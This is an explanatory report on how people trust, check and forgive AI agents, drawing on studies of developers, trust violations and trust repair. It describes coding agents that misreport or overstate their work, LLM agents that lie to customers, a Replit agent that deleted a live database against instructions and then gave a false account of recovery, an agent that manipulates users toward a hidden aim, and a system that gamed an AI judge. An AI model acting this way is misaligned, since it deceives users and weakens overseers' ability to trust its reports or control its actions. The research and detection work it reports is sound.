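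Others treated passing tests as proof that the code was right. Several of them recognised that this works only if the tests cover everything that matters. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the built-in tests caught none of the hidden defects, and one participant said "I assumed the solution was correct" after the tests passed.

Many people skimmed file names, summaries or the agent's stated reasons, looking for anything odd. This can catch a missing file or an unnecessary function, but it is a poor way to find mistakes that look normal.

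Some users also trusted the agent most where they knew least. One developer described accepting an agent's use of an unfamiliar software library: "I never used it, so yes you are right!" Another released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line and said they "looked legit". Users are least able to tell when the agent is wrong in these cases, though deferring to an agent that knows more can be sensible, and a check that would catch almost nothing may not be worth the time.

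One developer gave the same request to two different agents and felt more confident when they agreed. This comparison helps only if the two agents tend to make different mistakes.

The same developers could be very strict when the stakes were higher. One who worked on part of a larger system said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. People who adjust their checking to the stakes may be using their time well, if they can tell which jobs are risky.

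### What would persuade developers to hand over more

Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy. Of the 175 usable answers, 66 per cent called for greater reliability, such as getting the work right or understanding the project better. But 59 per cent also asked for at least one of the following:

- a clearer view of what the agent is doing and why (35 per cent)
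- firm limits on what it can reach or change (34 per cent)
- ways to undo or contain its mistakes (19 per cent)

One respondent would be happy to let an agent work freely as long as it could not easily cause "a large, silent failure".

Many of these developers would accept an imperfect agent if they could limit the damage from its errors. This is a sound basis for reliance, since the value of checking depends on how much could be lost as well as how often the agent fails. It also requires less human attention, because a barrier around sensitive files remains just as effective after many prompts.

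More detailed information about an agent's work is harder to use. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.9 per cent of respondents wanted a lasting record of what agents had done, but 42.1 per cent said they sometimes skipped or only partly read an agent's reasoning because they were short of time, tired or had too much information. In Wu and colleagues' survey, only 20 per cent of developers said they logged or audited agents' actions.

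How much freedom an agent gets seems to depend more on the person using it than on the type of work. Differences between developers explained 28 per cent of the variation in the autonomy they reported giving agents, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained only 2 per cent. The type of work would probably matter more if people relied on agents more for work the agents did more reliably. But most of the variation was unexplained, and some of it may reflect developers adjusting to particular tasks in their own ways.

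### Work other than programming

Evidence from other kinds of work is thin. The most relevant experiment is in Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants without professional software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of agent actions, such as spending money, sending messages, deleting things and opening private information. Some actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

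Salerno and colleagues report results from 113 participants, who explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when the agent asked. Writing rules in advance blocked less overreach than deciding on each action individually or leaving the review to an AI model. Participants had set most rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the prompt appeared. These results suggest that the problem with approval prompts extends beyond programmers, but the participants had no real money or messages at stake.

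Workplace and consumer surveys are broader, but they mostly concern AI in general and their results are mixed. According to BGNES's *50% of workers do not fully trust the artificial intelligence they use*, 56 per cent of employees in one survey said they had made mistakes at work by using AI without checking the facts. The security company F-Secure (2026) surveyed 1,500 chatbot users in Britain and America, and 35.5 per cent said they rarely or never check answers that sound confident.

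However, Onrec reports a British survey by UnlikelyAI in which respondents estimated that employees in their organisations spend 2 hours 41 minutes a week using AI and 2 hours 30 minutes checking or redoing its work. Both patterns could be true if some people check almost nothing and others redo nearly everything. The companies behind such surveys may also have products to sell, and estimates of other people's working hours are rough.

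Checking may also be harder outside programming. A developer can at least run the code, but a lawyer has no equivalent test for a contract drafted by an agent. Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at the Georgia Institute of Technology, observes in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026) that people usually know when they have finished making something. When to stop checking is much less obvious, she says, because they don't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like.

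Anthropic expects that the effort of checking an agent's work could slow the growth of trust in law, medicine and finance. That would happen if people hold back when they cannot easily check the work. But some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed deferred to the agent instead, and lawyers or accountants under the same time pressure might too.

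## How errors, deliberate choices and lies lower trust

An analyst asks an AI agent for a report on staff turnover by noon, in time for a board meeting. The report arrives at three o'clock, after the board has met. In one version, the agent underestimated how long the calculations would take. In another, it found a fault in the data at half past eleven and chose to rerun everything, putting accuracy ahead of the deadline. In a third, it lies about the delay, telling the analyst that it delivered the report at noon.

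In all three versions, the board doesn't get its report. Researchers call this a trust violation, meaning that the trusted party fell short of what the truster expected. If people blame a lack of skill, as with the mistake, it is a competence violation. If they blame dishonesty or bad principles, as with the cover-up, it is an integrity violation. The trade-off doesn't fit either label neatly, because the agent may have been skilled and honest but prioritized something other than what the analyst wanted.

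### Why one lie counts for more than one mistake

A single lie is stronger evidence of dishonesty than a single mistake is of low skill, because skilled people make mistakes but honest people rarely lie about their work.

In this invented example, a good analyst gets one job in ten wrong and a poor one gets four in ten wrong. An honest colleague gives a false account of their work once in 500 jobs, and a dishonest one does so once in ten. A manager starts out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that a new colleague is a poor analyst and a 10 per cent chance that they are dishonest.

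| What the manager suspects | Chance at the start | Chance after one bad event | Good results needed to return to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The colleague is poor at the job | 10% | 31%, after one mistake | 4 correct jobs |
| The colleague is dishonest | 10% | 85%, after one lie | 38 honest reports |

Under Bayes' rule, a mistake multiplies the odds that the colleague is poor at the job by four (0.4 divided by 0.1), while a lie multiplies the odds that they are dishonest by 50 (0.1 divided by 0.002). Good conduct also repairs the damage from a mistake faster than the damage from a lie. Poor analysts often get jobs wrong, so each correct job is useful evidence of skill. But even a dishonest colleague tells the truth nine times in ten, so each honest report is only weak evidence of honesty.

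A lie can also change how people interpret the original failure. Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, argue that deception signals that a harmful act was intentional. An analyst who learns that the agent lied about the delivery time may wonder whether the delay was deliberate.

Some evidence suggests that people reason about AI in this way. In *Alexa, how can I trust you again?*, Harris (2023) gave online participants short stories about an AI teammate that failed through either incompetence or a lack of integrity. Participants thought the causes of integrity failures were more likely to last than those of competence failures. But the results did not support most of Harris's predictions about how these judgements would relate to hopes of improvement, and a follow-up with live teams had too few people to be conclusive.

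### An explosion explained as an error or a choice

Kox and colleagues compared a mistake with a trade-off by giving people two explanations for the same kind of event. Their 44 participants, mostly Dutch students, each played two missions in a virtual world styled like a first-person shooter game. As scouts, they searched a forest or a deserted village for enemy troops, following a partner who could detect explosives. Half followed a human soldier and half a four-legged robot. An experimenter in the next room controlled both characters, but participants with the robot believed it acted on its own.

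Early in each mission, the partner announced that they had avoided an explosive. After the partner's next instruction, a bomb went off a few metres ahead without hurting anyone. The partner then explained what had happened. In one mission, the partner admitted giving bad advice and added, "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." In the other, the partner had deliberately chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Both explanations acknowledged the danger to the participant.

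Participants rated the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity three times per mission, using 11 statements and a scale of one to five. The table gives the averages for both kinds of partner combined.

| Explanation | Ground for trust | After the early success | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
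| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The explosion lowered ratings of the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, with ability falling the most. When the partner blamed an error, all three ratings rose again. Benevolence and integrity almost returned to their starting levels, but ability regained only a little over a third of what it had lost. When the partner described a choice, ability rose, integrity did not change significantly and benevolence fell further. Participants also liked the partner less after the choice explanation, though they were not significantly less willing to take it on another mission.

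Kox and colleagues had expected perceived ability to recover less when the partner admitted to a weak sensor. They suggest that admitting to bad advice may have worked as an apology. Some participants also seemed to blame the sensor rather than the partner, even when the partner was a robot and the sensor was part of it.

If the admission did work as an apology, that may account for some of the difference between the two explanations, because the choice explanation contained no admission of failure. There was also no mission without an explanation. Perceived ability rose by similar amounts after both explanations, so part of that recovery may have come from walking on for a while without another explosion. Time alone is less likely to explain the fall in perceived benevolence after the choice explanation, because it should have raised benevolence too.

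The results were much the same for human and robotic partners. This is weak evidence that people treat the two alike, because each group had only 22 people and both partners were characters on a screen. Participants rated the human soldier only 2.7 out of 5 for human-likeness, compared with 2.2 for the robot. They also had to follow their partner whether or not they trusted it, so the experiment measured perceived trustworthiness but not reliance.

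If the same pattern holds for the late report, the trade-off would make the analyst doubt the agent's priorities more than its skill. The damage probably depends on what the analyst would have chosen. Kox and colleagues think trained soldiers might have accepted the risky route more readily than students did, because soldiers learn to put the mission first. An analyst who would also have delayed the report to fix the data has little reason to think less of the agent. Kox and colleagues also suspect that a partner could limit the damage by stating its priorities beforehand, since students who learned them halfway through the mission may have felt that the partner had concealed them.

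### Teammates that behave unethically, disobey or break promises

The partner in that experiment had a defensible reason for putting people at risk, but *Towards Ethical AI* (Schelble, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) studied AI teammates that acted unethically. Forty teams, each with two people and one autonomous teammate, completed three missions. In each mission, the teammate did something ethical or unethical, then apologised or denied it.

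People who worked with an unethical AI teammate had less trust in it and in their team as a whole, even though their teams scored as well as the others and finished faster. Neither apologies nor denials effectively restored that trust.

*The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance* describes a very similar set-up but appears to reach a more hopeful conclusion, that trust in the AI had returned to its first-mission level by the third mission. The two findings may not conflict, because participants first rated their trust after the first mission, when the AI had already had a chance to behave unethically. A return to that level would undo later damage without restoring the trust people had before anything went wrong.

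Disobedience is different because it can serve the person who gave the order. *Constructive Disobedience* uses its title to describe cases where an agent disobeys an instruction in order to follow a higher rule or do what the person really wants. The late turnover report could be an example, if the analyst cared more about sound figures than about the noon deadline.

A person who sees only the refusal can't tell constructive disobedience from a fault, so an explanation should help. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), 38 people rated their trust in a robot repeatedly before and after it broke that trust. The robot explained itself to half of them. By the end, average trust in that group had nearly returned to its earlier level, at 7.89, while in the group that got no explanation it had reached only 6.21. An explanation may help less after a lie, because it can confirm that the agent meant to mislead.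 An honest explanation can also lower trust by revealing a motive that people dislike, as the further fall in perceived benevolence after the risky route shows.

Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues, in *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions*, compared a broken promise directly with other violations. In each of five rounds, participants lent real money to a human or robotic partner, who ran through a virtual maze collecting boxes to earn more. The partner promised a certain return beforehand. In the third and fourth rounds, the partner let them down in one of three ways:

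- ran into buildings and searched areas with no boxes, a failure of ability
- collected mainly red boxes, which earned money only for the partner and could not be shared, a failure of benevolence
- did well in the maze but sent back less than promised, a failure of integrity

Participants got the same amount back in each case, so any difference in trust had to come from the reason for the loss. As expected, perceived ability fell most for the clumsy partner. But the broken promise did not reduce perceived integrity or the amount people lent any more than the other violations did, which does not fit the idea that dishonesty hurts trust most. The effects of the violations did not depend on whether the partner was a human or a robot, although over time people lent more to a robot. Only 44 people took part, or about seven for each combination of partner and violation, so the experiment could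 easily have missed a substantial difference.

### How a lie slows recovery

Schweitzer and colleagues studied a much larger sample of 262 people, nearly all aged 19 to 22, and allowed more time for trust to recover. Participants played seven rounds of a game with what they thought was another person. In each round they had $6, which they could keep or pass to their partner. If they passed it, it tripled to $18 and the partner decided how much to return.

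The partner was fictitious and treated everyone the same, returning nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the other five. Participants saw what the partner did even in rounds when they had kept their money. Half of them also received handwritten notes before the first two rounds, in which the partner falsely promised to return $12.

Some participants received an apology or a new promise before the third round. Among the 61 who did not, the lies increased trust at first. In the second round, people who had received the false notes were 35 percentage points more likely than the others to pass their money. By the third round, after two betrayals, the two groups were equally wary.

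The lasting damage from deception appeared only once the partner began to behave well. People who had not been lied to regained trust faster, and the gap between the groups grew to 15 percentage points in the fourth round, 30 in the fifth and 36 in the sixth. These figures come from a statistical model of people's choices. In its long-run projection, about 89 per cent of people who were never deceived pass their money, compared with 52 per cent of those who were.

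The lies therefore seem to have made later good behaviour less convincing. This fits the invented example, in which it takes many honest reports to outweigh one lie. After the final round, participants who had been lied to rated their partner's trustworthiness at 2.2 out of 7, compared with 3.5 for those who had not, although both groups had seen the partner return the same amounts.

Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust damaged by deception never fully recovers, but a seven-round game is too short to establish that. The lies also persuaded more people to hand over their money in the second round and lose it, so part of the lasting distrust may come from the loss. On the other hand, trust was easier to recover in the game than it often is at work, because people saw their partner's good conduct even after they had stopped taking risks.

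No one seems to have published a version of this experiment with an AI agent as the partner. It would need agents that fail in the same way, with and without lying, and then do a long run of good work. The maze game left only one round for recovery. Jones and colleagues had AI assistants argue for wrong answers on purpose, but participants who got feedback learned only that the answers were wrong, not whether the assistant was mistaken or lying. It is therefore still unknown whether people would forgive a dishonest agent more or less readily than a dishonest person.

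### Blame for humans and machines

In more than 80 experiments for *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) showed people in the United States written scenarios describing the same action by either a human or a machine. They concluded that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes.

Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* reports that people judged a machine more harshly as the harm increased, and intention hardly mattered. Their judgement of a human depended on harm multiplied by perceived intention. In an accident, perceived intention is close to zero, so the product is small however great the harm, and people largely excuse the human but still condemn the machine. If the human seems to have meant the harm, people can judge the human more harshly than the machine. The World Economic Forum (2021) reports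 that people rated biased decisions in hiring and university admissions as slightly more harmful and less moral when a human made them.

Results from trust experiments are less consistent. *Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions* (Alarcon, 2021) reports that robots lost more perceived trustworthiness than humans after a violation, depending on the type of violation, and that failures of ability had much stronger effects than failures of benevolence or integrity. Kox and colleagues cite a later experiment that supports both halves of the rule. In it, people judged robots more harshly for failures of ability and humans more harshly for failures of benevolence or integrity. But in Kox and colleagues' own experiment and in the maze game, the effects of violations did not differ significantly between human and robotic partners.

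In the trolley problem, pulling a lever would sacrifice a few people to save many. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) reports that people expected robots to pull the lever, but were more lenient toward humans who did not. If people want machines to make cold calculations, they should be more forgiving of a robot that accepts a risk to complete a mission. The students in the virtual missions were not more forgiving, perhaps because the robot had put them at risk.

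Part of the disagreement may come from the difference between blame, which concerns who was responsible for a past event, and trust, which concerns what will happen next. In the studies that Zhou and colleagues pooled, people held artificial agents less responsible than humans but trusted them about as much. The analyst could blame the agent's maker for the cover-up and still refuse to believe the agent's next report.

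There is therefore good evidence that outsiders judging written stories are harder on machines for accidents and on humans for bad intentions. It is much less certain that people who have worked with the machine themselves judge this way. The two experiments that found no such pattern had only 44 participants each, so they don't refute it.

### What one lie shows about an AI agent

When people conclude from one lie that someone is dishonest, they assume that character is fairly stable. This is reasonable for a human colleague, but an agent's honesty can change sharply with its instructions.

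*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 AI models as agents dealing with simulated customers. The models lied about 24 to 25 per cent of the time without being told to, and about 69 per cent of the time when instructed to deceive. When a user catches an agent lying, the agent's prompt may therefore be the cause.

A lie is evidence about both the model and the situation, because some models lie more often than others in the same situation. With customers who began with little trust, 11 of the 18 models lied at least 20 per cent of the time without being told to. If all agents lied equally often in the same situation, one lie would not help the user judge whether this agent was worse than others. In the earlier example, it would multiply the odds by one instead of 50. The user would still have a good reason to distrust any agent in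 that situation. A lie becomes weaker evidence when either the model or the situation changes. A new model version, for example, might be more honest or less.

If an agent lies, there is reason to suspect other copies with the same model and instructions, because they probably share the tendency, whereas one human analyst's lie is little reason to suspect a colleague.

A false statement is not always a lie. The agent that reported a noon delivery might have misread a log. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that researchers must distinguish reliability failures from strategic deception. It also points out that an agent can mislead someone using only true statements. For example, the agent could report that the turnover figures were complete and fully checked, but leave out the delivery time.

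The analyst can respond sensibly without deciding what the agent intended. A wrong figure makes one report less useful, but a false account of the agent's own work makes all such accounts weaker evidence, and the analyst often relies on them to find wrong figures. Even an honest mistake in such an account is therefore a reason to check the agent's other claims against something it did not write.

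Each version of the missed deadline calls for a different response. If the agent underestimated the work, the analyst can allow more time and treat its estimates with caution. If it chose to be accurate rather than on time, the analyst can tell it which matters more next time, with no need to doubt its figures. If it gave a false delivery time, the analyst can check that claim and others against the system's records. Unlike with a person, the analyst can also run the same job ten times with the same model and instructions and count how often the false claim comes back.

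## False reports by agents and what happens when they go unnoticed

Suppose an agent ends a job with the message "All tests passed", and the analyst who assigned the job later doubts the message. The report is unfaithful if the claim is false or if nothing the agent did supports it. The agent may have misread a result, guessed, or misled the analyst, and each explanation needs different evidence.

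### Mistaken, unsupported or deceptive

| Type of claim | What happened | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken | The agent ran the tests and misread the result | A record that contradicts the claim and concerns the same version of the work |
| Unsupported | The agent ran only some of the tests, or none | A full record of the agent's actions, with nothing in it that establishes the claim |
| Deceptive | The agent read the failures correctly but reported success | A contradicting record, plus evidence that the agent had the right information and that the false claim served some purpose |

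An unsupported claim may still be true. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran a code-checking tool but kept only the line of output with the number of files checked and a note that the tool had made no fixes. The agent reported "All clean," although that line showed only that the check had finished. The claim was unsupported from the start, but nobody could have called it false until a later check found a formatting error.

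Deception is the hardest to establish. Doing so might take a record of the agent's reasoning, or repeated runs in which the agent makes the false claim only when its instructions reward doing so. Most users have neither, and they see the same message in all three cases.

Even researchers with full transcripts often can't tell why an agent made a false report. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, could not determine the cause of 48.17 per cent of the inaccurate reports they studied. Yang and colleagues could not resolve 56 of 395 disputed claims, even though the agent had already admitted a problem in each case. Asking the agent doesn't settle the cause, because its answer is another report about its own conduct and may also be false.

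In *AI Agents Lie About Being Done* (2026), Hinshelwood describes an agent that reported every task complete when half the tests were missing. He doesn't object to calling this a lie, but he sees the engineering problem as a process that relied solely on the agent's own report of whether its work was finished.

### False reports that developers noticed

Tang and colleagues analysed 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents between September 2024 and April 2026. They counted a problem only if the developer objected to it in the conversation. An AI model found 16,118 such problems. Two experts checked a sample of 200 and judged 93 per cent genuine.

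Agents misreported their own work in 22.58 per cent of these problems. Only breaking an explicit instruction (38.33 per cent) and misreading what the developer wanted (26.95 per cent) were more common. Typically, an agent claimed that an upload, test or new feature had worked, and the developer's next message showed that it had not. False reports and faulty code also appeared in the same sessions about 20 per cent more often than expected by chance, so reports may be less dependable when the code is faulty and the user most needs them.

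Over time, developers objected less often, but false reports made up a growing share of their objections. This doesn't mean that false reports became more frequent, because the total was shrinking. Part of the rise in share may come from a shift towards command-line agents, where false reports made up a larger share of problems. Within each type of tool, the rise was not statistically significant.

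Because the study relies on objections, it leaves out every false report that a developer believed.

### What agents get wrong about their own work

Yang and colleagues started with 1,221 of the false reports Tang and colleagues had identified. They kept cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. This gave them 339 classifiable claims, which they sorted into four categories and eleven subtypes.

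| Category | Share of claims | Subtypes (number of claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | Claiming that unfinished work was complete (110); promising that the work handles a situation it does not (71); treating an intermediate step as proof of the final result (56) |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | Wrong result of a check (21); wrong account of an action (13); wrong quantity (11) |
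| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | Unsupported cause (25); incorrect rule about how something works (17) |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | Evidence from the wrong object (13), the wrong version (12) or the wrong source (3) |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100 per cent because some claims belonged to more than one category.

Agents that overstated their success rarely invented the work they reported. In one case, a program was failing because its database had no tables. The agent added code to create them at startup and told the user that this ensured the tables would exist before anything needed them. The failure came to light only because the user restarted the program and got the same errors. When challenged, the agent found that its code discarded every database instruction because each block of instructions began with a comment.

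Passing tests didn't guarantee an accurate report either. Another agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded its changes to the wrong copy of the project. A third reported that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check it relied on had tested the old version.

In all these cases, the user noticed something wrong and the agent admitted it. The false claims that go unnoticed could be a different mix of types. For example, users can easily catch a feature that fails as soon as they try it, but they may never discover that the explanation of why it failed was wrong.

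### How common unfaithful reports are

To estimate how often agents make such claims, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample, regardless of whether users had complained. One researcher compared 435 reports with the records of the agents' work, and another verified the results. They found unfaithful claims in 162 reports, or 37.24 per cent. Of these, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

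This figure includes both trivial and serious errors. One agent in the study reported 14 items on a to-do list that had 10, which is much less serious than saying a fix is live when it is not. The sample also came from developers who had agreed to publish their sessions, so it may not represent work inside companies. But the count leaves out claims that the records neither confirmed nor refuted, some of which may have been false.

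If these reports were typical and errors were independent, someone who accepted five reports without checking would have a 90 per cent chance of accepting at least one unfaithful claim. The real chance is probably somewhat lower, because Tang and colleagues found that problems tend to persist from one session to the next in the same project, so other projects would have fewer.

A controlled test found even more overclaiming. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of code or documents, then compared each final report with a transcript of what the agent had opened. In two-thirds of runs, the agent skipped some files. In about four out of five of those, it didn't tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything.

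In runs with these misleading reports, the agent missed planted defects almost twice as often as in runs where it opened every file. The skipped files probably explain most of that gap. But the reports gave users no reason to check for skipped files, and a user who knew about them could have read them or asked the agent to go back.

### The cost of sorting out a false report

In the cases that Yang and colleagues followed up, dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.57 minutes, but one in ten cases took more than 32 minutes.

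The recorded time leaves out any time the user spent reading the agent's replies and deciding what to write next, so it understates how much time the user lost. It also includes time the agent spent finishing or repairing the work, some of which it would have spent even if it had reported honestly.

Users also expressed dissatisfaction more often in these cases, in 40.28 per cent of their messages compared with 17.90 per cent in other sessions. Without the messages that first challenged the agent, the figure was still 30.71 per cent.

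Some of this annoyance was probably about software that still didn't work, since the study didn't choose comparison sessions with similar failures. The study also measured the tone of messages, not trust, and someone can be annoyed with an agent and still believe its next report, or stop believing it without complaining.

### An automated detector

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses an AI model, GPT-6 Astra, to check an agent's report before anyone challenges it. Guided by four categories of unfaithful claim, it picks out each checkable claim, compares it with the records of the agent's work, and gives a verdict with evidence and reasons. In one case, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but FaithDetector found that users had to press a button to load more items.

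The researchers tested it on 2,356 claims and compared it with the same model given only a simple request to find unfaithful claims. The published scores imply roughly these numbers:

| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught, out of about 480 | 420 | 290 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 60 | 190 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, out of about 1,870 | 40 | 80 |

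FaithDetector scored 93.06 per cent on macro-F1, which reflects both misses and false alarms, and the simple request scored 80.42 per cent. About one in five claims was unfaithful before the check, compared with about one in 30 of those FaithDetector let through.

These results may be slightly too favorable, because the same team built the detector and labelled the claims, and both could share the same errors. FaithDetector also depends on good records. It can compare a claim such as "deployed and healthy" with the output of a health check, but it can't detect a fault that left no trace in the session. Nobody has yet tested whether its warnings change what people accept. If people stop checking claims it doesn't flag, the false claims it misses could do more harm than before.

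### Two cases from work

In the best-known workplace case, in July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a software development platform. He had told the agent to make no changes, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling the system back to an earlier state. This was false, and he recovered the data manually. SaaStr says the claim nearly prevented the recovery.

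SaaStr accuses the agent of trying to conceal the deletion and puts "lied" in quotation marks, but it also offers an innocent explanation for the false claim about recovery. The agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so it may not have known that a rollback was possible. The claim also made the damage look worse than it was, which wouldn't help cover up a failure. This suggests the claim was mistaken or unsupported, though it doesn't rule out deception. Lemkin could have checked the claim, since The Stack found that Replit's public guide said a rollback also reverses database changes.

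Lemkin said he would never trust Replit again, as quoted in California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised him a refund and said the company would separate test databases from live ones, improve rollbacks and add a mode in which the agent could only plan. Lemkin later went back to Replit and, according to SaaStr, built more than ten working apps with it.

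He told Fortune that if it happened again, he would challenge the agent's account of the damage instead of relying on it. So he seems to have changed what he would check more than whether he would use the agent. His vow never to trust Replit again did not predict well how much he would later rely on it.

In 2025 the journalist Evan Ratliff started a company in which all of his co-founders and employees were AI agents, and made a podcast about it. In Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, he said the agents would phone him without warning to describe work they had never done. He estimated that about 10 per cent of what they told him was made up, and said "at a certain point I just got used to it." The company kept going and released a product.

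Getting used to false reports is reasonable if they do little harm, but Ratliff said he still had to work out which statements were false. His estimate was a rough impression and could include only the inventions he had recognised. He set up the company partly to see what would go wrong, so he was probably more alert to false reports than an ordinary manager.

### Why hidden reports raise trust

A false report lowers trust in an agent only if somebody discovers that it is false. Until then it looks like a success, so a user who misses most of an agent's failures can come to trust the agent too much. People also use an agent's summary to decide what to check, so a false report makes them less likely to discover the error.

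Unnoticed false reports can make a less honest agent look better than an honest one. Suppose two agents each fail at ten jobs out of 100. The first reports all ten failures. The second reports success every time, and its user discovers three of the failures. To their users, the first agent appears to succeed 90 per cent of the time and the second 97 per cent, although both failed equally often.

Discovering a false report adds one failure to the second agent's record and also casts doubt on earlier successes that the user accepted on the agent's word. This happens even if the false report was innocent, though people have reason to weigh a lie more heavily than an error. If the user had tested only 20 of the 97 apparent successes, those 20 would still be good evidence of the agent's skill, but the other 77 would be much weaker evidence than they seemed before the discovery.

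Some failures can also stay hidden for a long time. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that reported "All tasks complete" after changing a database, although it had failed to add some table indexes. An index helps a database find information quickly, but the database can often work without one. A user might therefore notice only that it has become slow, long after accepting the report. People who judge agents by the false reports they have caught will mostly be judging by failures that appeared quickly.

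Training could also lead agents to systematically overstate what they have achieved, without any intention to deceive. Tang and colleagues suggest that current training may reward working code and confident claims of completion more than honest reporting, which is harder to measure. Yang and colleagues cite a system that learned to add assurances of success to its output, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making it more accurate.

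An AI teammate can also exploit people's trust to harm a team's decisions, as *Learning to Lie* (2025) found.

### When people learn that an AI has manipulated them

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, October 2026) compared people's views of an AI agent before and after they learned that it had been manipulating them. In the experiment, 488 people asked the agent for advice on everyday subjects such as work, money and privacy. The agent had a hidden, harmful aim, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money toward risky decisions.

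Of the participants, 250 had an ordinary conversation. The other 238 saw a warning after the agent's third reply, followed by labels on its manipulative messages and optional explanations of the tactics. Before and after the conversation, everyone rated from 0 to 100 how far they believed a statement the agent was promoting. Belief in the statement rose by 15.3 points among people who saw no warnings and by 3.3 points among those who did.

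The manipulation did little to damage people's trust in the agent while it was hidden. After the conversation, people who received no warnings rated their trust in the agent's good intentions at 5.02 out of 7, compared with 3.51 for those who received warnings.

The researchers then told everyone what the agent had been trying to do and asked them to rate its advice again. The table gives average ratings on a scale of one to seven, before and after this disclosure.

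| Rating of the advice | No warnings: before | No warnings: after | Warnings: before | Warnings: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.91 | 3.93 | 3.76 | 3.15 |
| Well-rounded | 4.54 | 3.66 | 3.20 | 2.73 |
| Biased | 4.30 | 5.28 | 5.55 | 5.85 |
| Helpful | 4.74 | 4.09 | 3.70 | 3.29 |
| Plan to act on it | 4.24 | 3.63 | 3.23 | 2.81 |

People who weren't warned changed their minds about the advice, but their plans to act on it fell by only 0.61 points. They may have had good reason to keep some of the advice, since the question was about acting on "at least some" of it, and even a manipulative adviser can make sensible suggestions. The study recorded only what people said they would do. Participants also didn't rate the disputed belief again, so it is unclear whether the disclosure undid the agent's influence.

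By the end, both groups knew about the hidden aim, but those who had seen no warnings still had a higher opinion of the advice. People who discover a hidden aim late may therefore keep more trust in the agent than those who discover it early. But the warnings also gave people more detail about the agent's tactics, which could explain some or all of the difference.

Even people who saw the warnings confronted the agent about its motives in fewer than one in 20 of their messages. They disputed what it said about six times as often, and did not push back at all in about 40 per cent of messages.

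The warnings were also better than users could expect in practice, because they were based on the agent's hidden plan. When the researchers had an AI model identify the tactics from the conversation alone, its answers barely agreed with those of human judges.

Participants also came to trust AI in general less. By the end of the study, both groups were less willing to act on an AI assistant's advice without checking it and less inclined to think that AI assistants are honest about their aims. Each rating fell by 0.3 to 0.6 points. A single agent that researchers built to manipulate people is weak evidence about other assistants, but it did show participants how easily they could miss a hidden aim. No group talked to an honest agent, so the experiment can't show how much of this general decline in trust the manipulation caused.

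## What repairs trust after a failure

When a user points out an error, an AI agent will usually apologise, explain what went wrong and promise to be more careful. Research on whether such words restore trust began with people. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin, Cooper and Dirks (2004) had participants watch a job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return in a previous job. The accusation was either that the accountant didn't know the tax rules well enough (a competence violation) or that the accountant had broken them on purpose (an integrity violation). The accountant then either apologised or denied responsibility. Apologising restored more trust than denial when the accusation was incompetence, but less when it was dishonesty.

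*Trust in human-robot collaboration* (Nagy, 2023) gives the usual explanation for why apologies work better after mistakes than after dishonesty. People read much more into one dishonest act than into one mistake, so admitting a mistake does little harm, and the apology may suggest that the person will take more care. Admitting dishonesty, however, confirms the truster's suspicion. Kox and colleagues similarly distinguished errors from deliberate choices and concluded that trust is harder to repair after a deliberate choice.

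### What each response tells the truster

| Response | What it tells the truster | Why it might restore trust |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | The other party admits a fault and regrets it | It suggests that they accept the truster's standards and will try to meet them |
| Explanation | Why the failure happened | The truster can judge whether it is likely to happen again |
| Denial | The other party was not to blame | If this is true, the failure says little about them |
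| Promise | They will do better | It gives the truster something definite to expect and to check |
| Compensation | They will make up for the loss | It reduces the harm and can show good will, because it costs them something |

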